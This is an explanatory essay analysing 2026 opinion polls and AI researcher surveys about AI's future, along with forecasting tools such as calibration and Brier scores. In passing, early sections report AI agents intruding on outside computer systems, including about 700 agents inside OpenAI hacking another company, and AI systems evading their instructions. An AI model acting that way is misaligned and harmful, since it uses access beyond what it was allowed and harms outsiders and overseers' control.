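# Is Public Pessimism About AI Warranted? How People Form and Test Beliefs About AI's Future

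## What it means for pessimism about AI to be warranted

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys of American opinion about artificial intelligence (AI), all with randomly drawn samples. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. Roser also cites a September 2026 poll in which 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

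Whether pessimists about AI have good grounds depends on which outcome they fear, because some outcomes are much harder to check than others. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts how AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on outsiders' computer systems during 2026. Investigators can document what happened in those cases. The effect of AI on employment will take decades to play out, and economists may still disagree about it afterwards. Nobody would be left to confirm a prediction of human extinction if it came true.

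### Feeling, forecast and wish

People use "pessimism" to mean three things. A *pessimistic feeling* is being more worried than hopeful about AI, which pollsters measure by asking, for example, whether a person is "more concerned than excited". A *pessimistic forecast* is a belief that a specific bad outcome is likely, ideally with a probability and a date. The *wish to slow AI down* is a preference about what companies and governments should do.

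A translator could, without contradicting herself, combine different feelings about AI, predictions about its effects and views on how fast it should advance. She might feel uneasy whenever AI comes up, yet expect it to do little harm and see no reason for anyone to slow down. Or she might enjoy working with it every day and put the chance that it eliminates most translation jobs by 2035 at 80%, yet want it to advance at full speed because she thinks cheap translation for everybody is worth the loss of her profession. Or she might be cheerful about AI and think a disaster unlikely, yet want the companies to slow down because she considers even a 3% chance of disaster too high.

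Real respondents split in much the same way. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of AI researchers thought that good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* shows that the questionnaire had one item on the probability of each outcome and another on how fast respondents would like AI to progress. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion in nine countries, likewise measured the perceived benefits and risks of AI on separate scales, since a person may rate both highly.

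Ordinary Americans show a similar gap between what they expect and what they want. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from June and July, 39% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years, while 68% said the government had done too little to regulate it. More than a quarter of the sample must therefore have found regulation too weak without forecasting a negative impact. (Wanting more regulation is a close relative of wanting AI to slow down, though someone could easily want the one without the other.)

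People can expect AI to do grave harm without making it a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a poll of registered voters by the magazine The Argument, found that 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter who can choose only two issues can dread extinction and still choose rent and health care.

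The distinction matters because evidence of one kind of pessimism is easily mistaken for evidence of another. The 73% in Roser's poll expressed concern, but a person who gives extinction a 1% chance may reasonably be very concerned about it, so the figure doesn't show how many Americans forecast extinction. Wanting to slow AI down is even further from a forecast, because it depends on how much risk a person will accept and whether she thinks a slowdown would help. Most respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Support for a slower pace ranges from 55% to 77% across the five polls in Hendrix's comparison, all of which used different wording.

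### Warrant and truth

A belief is *warranted* when the evidence that the believer has, or could reasonably get, supports it well. Philosophers more often speak of justification, and they disagree about what it is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification*, some tie it to how likely the belief is to be true, others to how likely it is to be knowledge, and others to whether the believer formed it responsibly. The evidence-based definition is the most practical for beliefs about AI because other people can examine the evidence now, before they know how AI will turn out.

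A true belief can lack warrant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* retells an example from Plato, in which a lawyer uses clever but bad arguments to talk a jury into a belief that happens to be true. The same kind of arguments would have convinced the jurors of a falsehood. Suppose someone watched a thriller in 2010 and concluded from it that AI programs would one day break into companies' computers. In the summer of 2026, some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The viewer's belief came true, but he had no good reason for it when he formed it.

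The reverse case, a well-supported belief that turns out false, is common in forecasting. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By September 2026 the score was 94%. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gives two reasons why his forecasts that year were too slow. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends. That was reasonable given the evidence, though it turned out to be wrong. Second, he had not fully grasped that a rise in such scores from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, which he could have worked out at the time. A forecast can therefore miss because of both a reasonable judgement and an avoidable mistake,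 and we can't tell the two apart from the final score alone.

Two people can hold the same belief with different degrees of warrant, because warrant depends on evidence. An engineer who has watched AI systems evade their instructions has direct evidence that this happens. A shop assistant who has only read the engineer's account in a newspaper may also have good grounds for worry, if both the engineer and the newspaper are trustworthy. Worry itself is neither true nor false, so its warrant can come only from the beliefs behind it. A wish to slow AI down also depends on beliefs, but it involves a judgment about how much risk a society ought to run, which no amount of evidence can settle.

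### Which claims anyone can check

Claims about the future of AI fall into three rough classes. Some are *dated and measurable*, like Todd's forecast about FrontierMath, which specified a test, a score and a deadline. Little more than a year later, the forecast was clearly far too low.

A claim of this kind can still be grave. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chances that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They gave 18 of the risks a probability above 10% if business went on as usual. Statisticians can count deaths and dollars, though they may disagree about how many to attribute to AI. The forecast as a whole can also be tested in 2030, since 18 risks at more than 10% each imply an average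 of at least 1.8 catastrophes (fewer separate events, if one disaster counts under several risks). But it assumes business as usual, so it can't be tested if governments and companies take strong precautions.

Other claims are *slow and contested*. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll from March, found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. To test whether AI had reduced total employment after 20 years, an economist would have to compare the number of jobs in 2046 with the number there would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Somebody can count the bookkeepers a company replaces with software, but jobs that exist because AI made a new service affordable are harder to identify, and recessions will also have changed the totals. People will be able to revise their views as evidence accumulates, but they may never get a conclusive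 answer.

The remaining class is claims about *unique or final* outcomes, and extinction is the clearest case. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems behave in line with human values, estimated in September 2026 that AI had a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times. His claim has a date, but there is no *base rate* for it, meaning no record of how often such a thing has happened in comparable cases. If humans survive to 2036, that won't refute his estimate, because a probability a little above 10% still makes survival more likely. Such claims are *hard to test* because no observation available soon would confirm or refute them. Many slow and contested claims share this problem to some degree.

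### Putting a number on a belief

A probability such as Hubinger's expresses a *degree of belief*. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance expects it as much as they would expect to draw the only red ball from a bag of ten. The Hungarian news site Portfolio makes this point in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) about a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. That figure was the researchers' judgment about a risk without precedent, rather than a calculation from observed frequencies.

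Before anyone can compare such a number with events, the forecast needs *resolution criteria*, which are rules, fixed in advance, for what will count as the event having happened. The rules need to be precise, and someone has to collect the data needed to apply them. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an attempt to use an AI forecasting system to judge a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. "End" was too vague, so the question became whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7%, partly because the United States does not routinely track colds across the population, so even a real halving might be hard to demonstrate.

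Small changes in wording can also change the forecast. The researchers surveyed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave even odds that machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047, but gave the same odds for all occupations being fully automatable only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this gap of roughly seven decades among the framing effects that limit expert surveys. A precise forecast can also leave AI's role unclear. "US unemployment will exceed 10% in December 2030" is easy to check, but even if it proved correct, that would not show that AI was the cause.

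A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen about as often as she predicts. For example, about 70% of the events to which she gave a 70% chance should occur. Judging calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, because a single outcome gives almost no evidence about whether 70% was the right probability for that event.

The usual measure of overall accuracy is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For one yes-or-no question it is

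(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score for a whole record is the average over all its questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25 whatever happens.

Squaring the gap has a useful consequence, which is that exaggeration does not pay. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but announces q instead, the score she should expect is

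p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the uncertainty the forecaster cannot avoid, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p. If she believes 70% and says so, she should expect a score of 0.21. If she says 100% to sound more impressive, she should expect 0.30.

Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very informative. If 60 of 200 yes-or-no questions about AI turn out "yes", a forecaster who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but her answers don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Her Brier score is 0.21. Another forecaster gives 90% to 50 of the questions, of which 45 turn out "yes", and 10% to the other 150, of which 15 do. He is also perfectly calibrated, but because he has separated the likely events from the unlikely ones, his score is a better 0.09.

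Forecasters' scores are comparable only when their questions are equally hard. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, points out that in mid-October it was easier to say whether Scotland would declare independence by the end of the month than whether Vladimir Putin would be president of Russia at the end of 2030. He also reports that, on one index of accuracy, a typical superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) does as well as a person who gave a 68.9% probability to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not. That hypothetical record has a Brier score of about 0.10, which is much better than guessing but far from perfect.

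### Whose judgements

Superforecasters owe their name to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent decades collecting experts' testable predictions and checking them. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* recounts a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. They earned this reputation mostly on geopolitics, and their skill may or may not carry over to AI. AI researchers know the technology much better, but building a system is different work from predicting how it will affect society. The leaders of AI companies see systems before they are released, but a lot of their money depends on what people believe about those systems. Commentators disagree widely. The newsletter Understanding AI places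 the writer Nate Soares, who believes that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, at one end of the range and sceptics who consider AI practically useless at the other. The public is by far the largest group, and most of its members have never put a probability and a date on what they fear.

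## Opinion polls: what the public feels and expects

Pollsters rarely ask people for a probability or a date. They ask whether AI makes people feel concerned, does more harm than good, or is moving too fast, and they offer a handful of answers. The results depend a good deal on which answers they offer, even in the five surveys that Roser picked for their quality.

All five polls used random samples, which pollsters call *probability samples*. Quinnipiac University dialled random phone numbers. The other four pollsters questioned members of standing panels recruited at random, mostly by post. Roser left out polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked its own random panel the same question, 3% agreed.

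### Five surveys and five questions

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) contains the longest-running of the five questions. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes respondents feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey, run with Bentley University, that asked people to compare the harm AI does with the good. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post that asked people to rate AI as good or bad for society. The table also includes the questions from Quinnipiac's March poll and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey. People who were unsure or gave no answer make up the rest of each row.

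| Survey (2026) | Dates and sample | What it asked about | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28; 3,488 adults | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, with Bentley | May 4–11; 3,270 adults | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19; 1,320 adults | AI's impact on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
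| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23; 1,397 adults | Whether AI will do more harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | not offered | 34% |
| Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October 9–13; 2,545 adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% | not offered | 42% |

Only Annenberg and Quinnipiac asked about the future. Pew's question measures a pessimistic feeling, and Gallup and Ipsos asked people to judge AI as it is now. Someone who finds AI useful today but dreads what it will do by 2036 could truthfully give Ipsos a positive answer and Annenberg a negative one.

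In the two surveys without a middle answer, 34% and 42% of people were positive, compared with only 9% to 18% in the three surveys that had one. The negative share changes less, from 55% and 57% without a middle answer to between 39% and 52% with one. Many people who lean mildly towards AI seem to choose the middle answer when they can, while people who lean against it seem more willing to say so. The comparison is rough because the questions also differ in subject. A proper test would ask random halves of the same sample the same question, with a middle answer for one half and without it for the other.

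The effect on the headline is still large. Among people who took a side, 85% were negative in Pew's survey and 58% in Ipsos's, so a writer could accurately describe American opinion in 2026 as either "more than five to one against AI" or "about four to three against AI."

A middle answer is also hard to interpret. People may choose "equally concerned and excited" because they feel both strongly or because they have hardly thought about the matter. In March, Quinnipiac University asked about the two feelings separately and found 80% of Americans very or somewhat concerned and 35% very or somewhat excited. Those shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of Americans must have been both.

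The answers to one poll question come close to contradicting the claim in Roser's title that the result is the same "no matter how you ask". Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) describes a poll of 1,000 people in May, in which 35% agreed that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither. The two-point difference is well within the margin of error. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, so the favourable wording may have slightly raised the share who agreed. The question also asked people to weigh benefits against risks, and a person can think AI is worth having and still be more concerned than excited about it.

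The choice of subject matters even more than the wording. Annenberg asked about AI's likely impact on 13 areas of life, and responses ranged from 57% positive and 16% negative for medical research to 6% positive and 69% negative for personal privacy. A pollster can therefore get a more favorable result by asking about medicine. Idaho Business Review's *Americans hold favorable views on AI benefits despite concerns* (2026) reports a poll from Build American AI, a group that promotes the technology, in which 61% agreed that AI might help cure disease and 64% believed it would make the US more competitive against China. In Annenberg's survey, only 5% expected AI to have a positive impact on "U.S. competition with China" and 43% expected a negative one. Annenberg's respondents may have been thinking of a more dangerous rivalry, which could develop even if AI made the US more competitive.

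### Who has changed their minds

The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It had risen to 52% by the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew changed its wording after the 2021 survey, which had included a short definition and the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". But the figure moved by only one point when the wording changed, so the new wording is unlikely to explain the later jump. ChatGPT came out just before the jump, though the timing alone can't show that it was the cause.

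Other pollsters found a different trend. According to Gallup, the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% the following March. The share with no opinion fell by seven points and the share expecting more good by only four, so much of the increase may have come from people making up their minds rather than from optimists changing theirs. Whether Americans soured on AI in the past year or three years ago depends on which polls one trusts, and there is no strong reason to prefer any of them.

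Pew's flat average hides two large movements that cancelled out. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows the following shares who were more concerned than excited:

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 45% | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 31% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

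People at the ends of the political spectrum account for most of this. Concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It hardly changed among moderates in either party. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years also rose, from 58% in 2024 to 75%, while the Republican share barely changed.

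If both groups were simply learning from the same news about AI, it is hard to see why one would become more worried and the other less. They may instead be following politicians they like. A more charitable explanation is that they worry about different things. In Pew's surveys, liberals are 31 points more likely than conservatives to say that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor. A person who cares a lot about inequality could reasonably be alarmed by developments that don't worry others.

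Attitudes toward AI have shifted as much by age as by party. In 2021, adults under 30 were the most enthusiastic group in the country. Tynes (2026) reports in *Pew: Young Americans grow more wary of AI as job fears rise* that the share of them who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% that year to 11% in 2026, while the share who were more concerned rose from 31% to 55%. Pew Research Center (2026) found that most of the rise in concern among people over 30 happened in the first two years, whereas concern among the young has continued to rise. Gallup also found growing pessimism among adults aged 18 to 29, with the share who think AI does more harm than good rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

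Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for why young adults have become more negative about AI, because they use it a great deal, and more than older adults do. In the population as a whole, people who use AI more do tend to have a better opinion of it, though people who like AI may simply use it more. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month were negative about its impact on the country and 9% were positive, while heavy users split evenly at 29% each. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of the people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything, but the first group was also more likely to be very excited.

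### "Concerned", "high risk" and "likely"

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". A couple of weeks later, 33% told Ipsos there was a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI. Two polls that used the word "likely" got quite different results, with 27% of registered voters in The Argument's poll from May and June and 53% in an opt-in YouGov survey from October 2025.

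A person can be very concerned about extinction while thinking it very unlikely. Quinnipiac's question also referred only to AI that "could potentially threaten" survival, which may never happen. Roser reads the 73% as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival, which is fair if "a risk" includes very small ones.

"High risk" is stronger, but in ordinary speech it mixes the chance of an outcome with how bad it would be. Doctors call a pregnancy high-risk when complications are more likely than usual, even if most such pregnancies end well. Ipsos's respondents judged extinction alongside hacking, job losses and other dangers, and some may have meant that the risk was high for something so terrible.

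"Likely" comes closest to a forecast, because most people use it for things they think will probably happen. But if the poll question gives no date, we can't tell how soon they expect it. Someone who believes machines will replace humans within the next 5,000 years could call extinction likely without fearing for her grandchildren.

Suppose a woman gives extinction from AI a 5% chance this century. She could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned. She might say yes or no to "high risk", depending on what she took "high" to mean, and she would have to say that extinction was not likely. So the 73%, the 33% and the 27% could all come from one public whose beliefs hadn't changed. It would be a mistake to read any of the three as a probability, for example by taking the third of Americans who see a high risk to mean that Americans put the chance of extinction at a third.

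The gap between 27% and 53% is harder to explain, since the two polls used the same word. Growing alarm can't be the reason, because the higher figure is older. YouGov's method of recruiting its panel and other details of the questions may have contributed. The results are too far apart for either to be a reliable estimate of the share of Americans who forecast the end of humanity.

Fear for human survival can also be fear of people misusing AI. When asked which worried them more, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The two fears call for different evidence. Someone worried about misuse has to think about terrorists and governments, and may not care whether AI systems develop their own goals.

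### Slower, but not stopped

Polls agree more closely on what ought to happen. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from a probability panel in late September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. A CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults earlier that month found the same preference for slowing AI development rather than stopping it completely.

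A halt that ends once AI systems pass a safety test is evidently much more popular than a permanent one. When Quinnipiac University offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% said they should slow down. Even more people, 86%, favoured making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

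These answers show a clear preference for slowing down, but little about how much delay people would accept or what they would give up for it. Slowing down might mean a month of extra testing or a ten-year ban on larger models. Respondents seem to know that delay has drawbacks, since most people in the CBS poll thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. In Labow's survey, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to call keeping AI under human control an important government priority, and the same was true of promoting innovation. A government that tried to do both would at some point have to choose between them, and the polls offer little guidance on how.

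Annenberg's surveys offer an unusually clear example of people changing what they want without changing what they expect. The centre interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. Opposition to new data centres near respondents' homes rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Comparing each person's two answers gives nearly the same result. The rise in opposition evidently had some cause other than growing pessimism about AI in general. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of those who opposed a local data centre cited electricity costs as one reason.

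### Other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. When Pew Research Center surveyed the United States and 24 other countries in 2025, about half of adults in the US, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16% in South Korea. No more than three in ten adults in any country were mainly excited.

Pew repeated the question in 37 countries in 2026. The median share of people who were more concerned than excited (the middle value when the countries are ranked) was 37%, and the median share who felt both equally was 41%, according to Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). Very few countries had more people who were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

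Gallup also polled 37 countries in 2026, and *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of them, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) adds that worry was high in Western countries. People can feel positive about something without being excited by it, so the 37-country result can be reconciled with the previous one, though the two sound like opposites.

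Another international survey let people report both kinds of feeling. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in spring 2025. It found that 59% agreed that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year before, and 52% agreed that such products made them nervous, also an increase. At least 11% must therefore have agreed with both statements. North Americans and Europeans were generally more nervous and less excited. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half were nervous.

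Differences between countries show that the technology's abilities can't by themselves explain pessimism about AI. AI models from the same American and Chinese companies are in use around the world, yet concern was about three times as common in Italy as in South Korea. Neither country is necessarily wrong, since the same model could be a greater danger to workers in one economy than in another.

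Expecting AI to take jobs does not alone explain why people feel bad about it, since most people in a country can expect job losses while few are mainly concerned about AI. In the CBS poll, Americans who expected job losses were more pessimistic about other things too. But around seven in ten South Koreans or more also expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and South Koreans are among the most likely to say it will increase inequality. Even so, 61% of them are equally concerned and excited and 21% are mainly excited, which leaves fewer than one in five mainly concerned.

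Ignorance doesn't explain the pattern well either. In Germany, 41% of people who had heard little or nothing about AI were mainly concerned, compared with 26% of those who had heard a lot. People who had heard more about AI were more optimistic in many other countries too. Across countries, however, greater awareness goes with greater concern. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) compares medians for 18 high-income and 18 middle-income countries. In the high-income countries, 50% had heard a lot about AI and 40% were mainly concerned, compared with 27% and 31% in the middle-income countries. In about half of the countries surveyed, people who had heard a lot were more likely to expect job losses, even though they often felt better about AI.

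Income per head was much more closely related to whether people expected AI to lead to fewer jobs than to how concerned they were about AI overall. A median of 55% in high-income countries expected fewer jobs, compared with 36% in middle-income ones, partly because more people in middle-income countries were unsure. American politics can't fully explain the concern, which rose in a single year by nine points in Sweden, eight in Poland and seven in the Netherlands. Trust in government, the jobs people do and the news they follow are all possible explanations, but comparing a few dozen countries that differ in all of these ways can't separate their effects.

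### What a poll can measure

Polls are good at measuring the direction of opinion, and all five American surveys agree on it. Polls can also measure intensity. In the Ipsos poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good, so committed pessimists outnumber committed optimists by a much larger ratio than the totals of 57% and 42% suggest. Polls measure trends reliably only when the pollster keeps the question the same, and even then different questions can show different trends, as the Pew and Gallup records do.

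It is less clear whether the answers are considered forecasts. People whom Annenberg interviewed twice gave fairly similar answers about AI's impact on the country both times (a correlation of 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so they were not answering at random. But similar answers could come from a stable mood rather than a considered view.

Answers to questions about jobs give some reason to suspect that many are closer to moods than to forecasts. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 10 years. Pew found that 71% expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, or 83% of those who chose an answer other than "not sure". Doubling the period seems to have made very little difference. Some respondents may have good reasons to think that the losses will come early and last, but people estimating AI's effect by a certain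 year would probably have paid more attention to the year.

The size of a majority also does not show whether it is right. Pew would have recorded the same 71% whether those Americans had studied the labour market for years or had read one alarming headline. Finding out which of them have good grounds for their view requires looking at what they know and at what is happening to jobs.

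## Surveys of AI researchers and other experts

AI researchers have evidence about the technology that most of the public lacks, so their forecasts might be better grounded. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed them four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest results. It came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before nearly two years of rapid progress.

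According to Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 after removing those it had invited by mistake. It thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research.

### A median of 10% and a mean of 18%

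In the best-known question, respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

The mean is so much higher than the median because a few people gave very high answers. If five researchers answer 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 70%, the median is 5%, the middle answer. The mean is 17.4%, higher than four of the five answers, and most of it comes from the 70% answer. If that researcher answered 95% instead, the mean would rise to 22.4% and the median would stay at 5%. Answers can't go below 0%, so no low answer could offset hers. The real answers have a similar shape. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%,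 and the mean was 16.2%.

The median describes the researcher in the middle, so a journalist reporting how much risk "the typical researcher" sees should use it rather than the mean of 18%. The mean is the probability an outsider should adopt if she decides to trust one researcher, picked at random, and doesn't yet know which.

The median doubled from 5% to 10% in a year, which overstates how much more pessimistic researchers became. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump that far when only a few of them change their minds. AI Impacts asked the question in three slightly different versions, and across all three, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. The mean, which is less sensitive to rounding, rose by about two points.

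Respondents who took the risk seriously disagreed about whether to slow down. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share who wanted a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. Respondents agreed more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

### When machines can do everything

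The researchers also estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave this even odds of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. But when AI Impacts asked in the latest round when every *occupation* would be automatable, they answered 2098. The gap between the two dates has narrowed from 69 years in the 2023 survey to 56.

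AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, wondered whether respondents expected people to bar AI from at least one job. That would explain a late date for machines taking over every job, but the question was about when they would be able to. Alternatively, the word "occupation" may make people think of a particular surgeon or priest, and it is harder to imagine replacing that person than automating a list of tasks.

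Whatever the cause, quoting only one of the two dates can make the upheaval sound nearer or further away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that the earlier, task-based date had received far more coverage. Its analysis of the 2023 answers combined the two questions and estimated a 50% chance by 2073, 26 years later than the task-based date.

### Who answers

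The 2024 survey was sent to nearly 20,000 people, and only about 760 of them gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of 10% or more. Applying the results to researchers in general requires assuming that those who didn't reply would have given similar answers. Critics suspect that worried people were more eager to take part.

Grace answers these objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with figures from the 2023 survey, to which 15% of those invited responded. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid participants, which should have attracted some people without strong feelings about the subject. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so very few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

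Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Committed worriers therefore can't have produced the headline figure in 2023.

This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but a researcher who can hardly remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines has little evidence about what they would do. Her estimate of 5% may be no better informed than a thoughtful accountant's. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. They are better informed, but critics suspect they were also more likely to reply.

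Some bias may remain. Grace suggests testing for it by paying a random group of researchers much more than the usual $50 and checking whether the extra people this attracts give different answers. That would tell us more than any argument about the wording of an invitation.

### What the question suggests

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint, that asking about extinction in this way encourages people to see AI as an existential threat. Grace replies that half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction. She also points out that differently worded questions got similar answers.

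The answers in 2023 were not perfectly consistent, however. The median estimate was 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances, and 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The second is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, and rounding may account for much of the difference. Mentioning a loss of control may also have made the outcome easier to picture.

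A more serious worry is that people who aren't used to small probabilities may say "5%" when they mean "almost certainly not". In one experiment, researchers first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to give the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than answers to the ordinary question.

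Grace doubts that this explains her results. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 25% or 50%, and it would be strange if all of them meant something tiny. Her argument makes a true median of one in a million unlikely, but it doesn't rule out 1% or 2%. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of the next sample the lightning examples.

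### Whether researchers can forecast

Even a perfectly representative sample of researchers who said exactly what they meant could be wrong about the future. Grace largely concedes this, writing that their forecasts are inconsistent and that they disagree so widely that most of them must be fairly inaccurate. The sharp changes in their dates are another reason for caution. In the two years between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, the expected arrival of machines that can do every task moved 17 years closer. Revising a forecast after a surprise is sensible, but a revision that large suggests the earlier forecasts contained little reliable information about the date.

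She still sees two reasons to survey researchers. People used to claim that nobody who worked on AI was worried about extinction, and the survey refutes that. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and she would rather they used the guesses of many informed people than the unstated guess of one official. Both points are sound. The survey gives members of the public good reason to stop thinking of the danger as science fiction, but much less reason to adopt the median estimate as their own.

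### What researchers worry about unprompted

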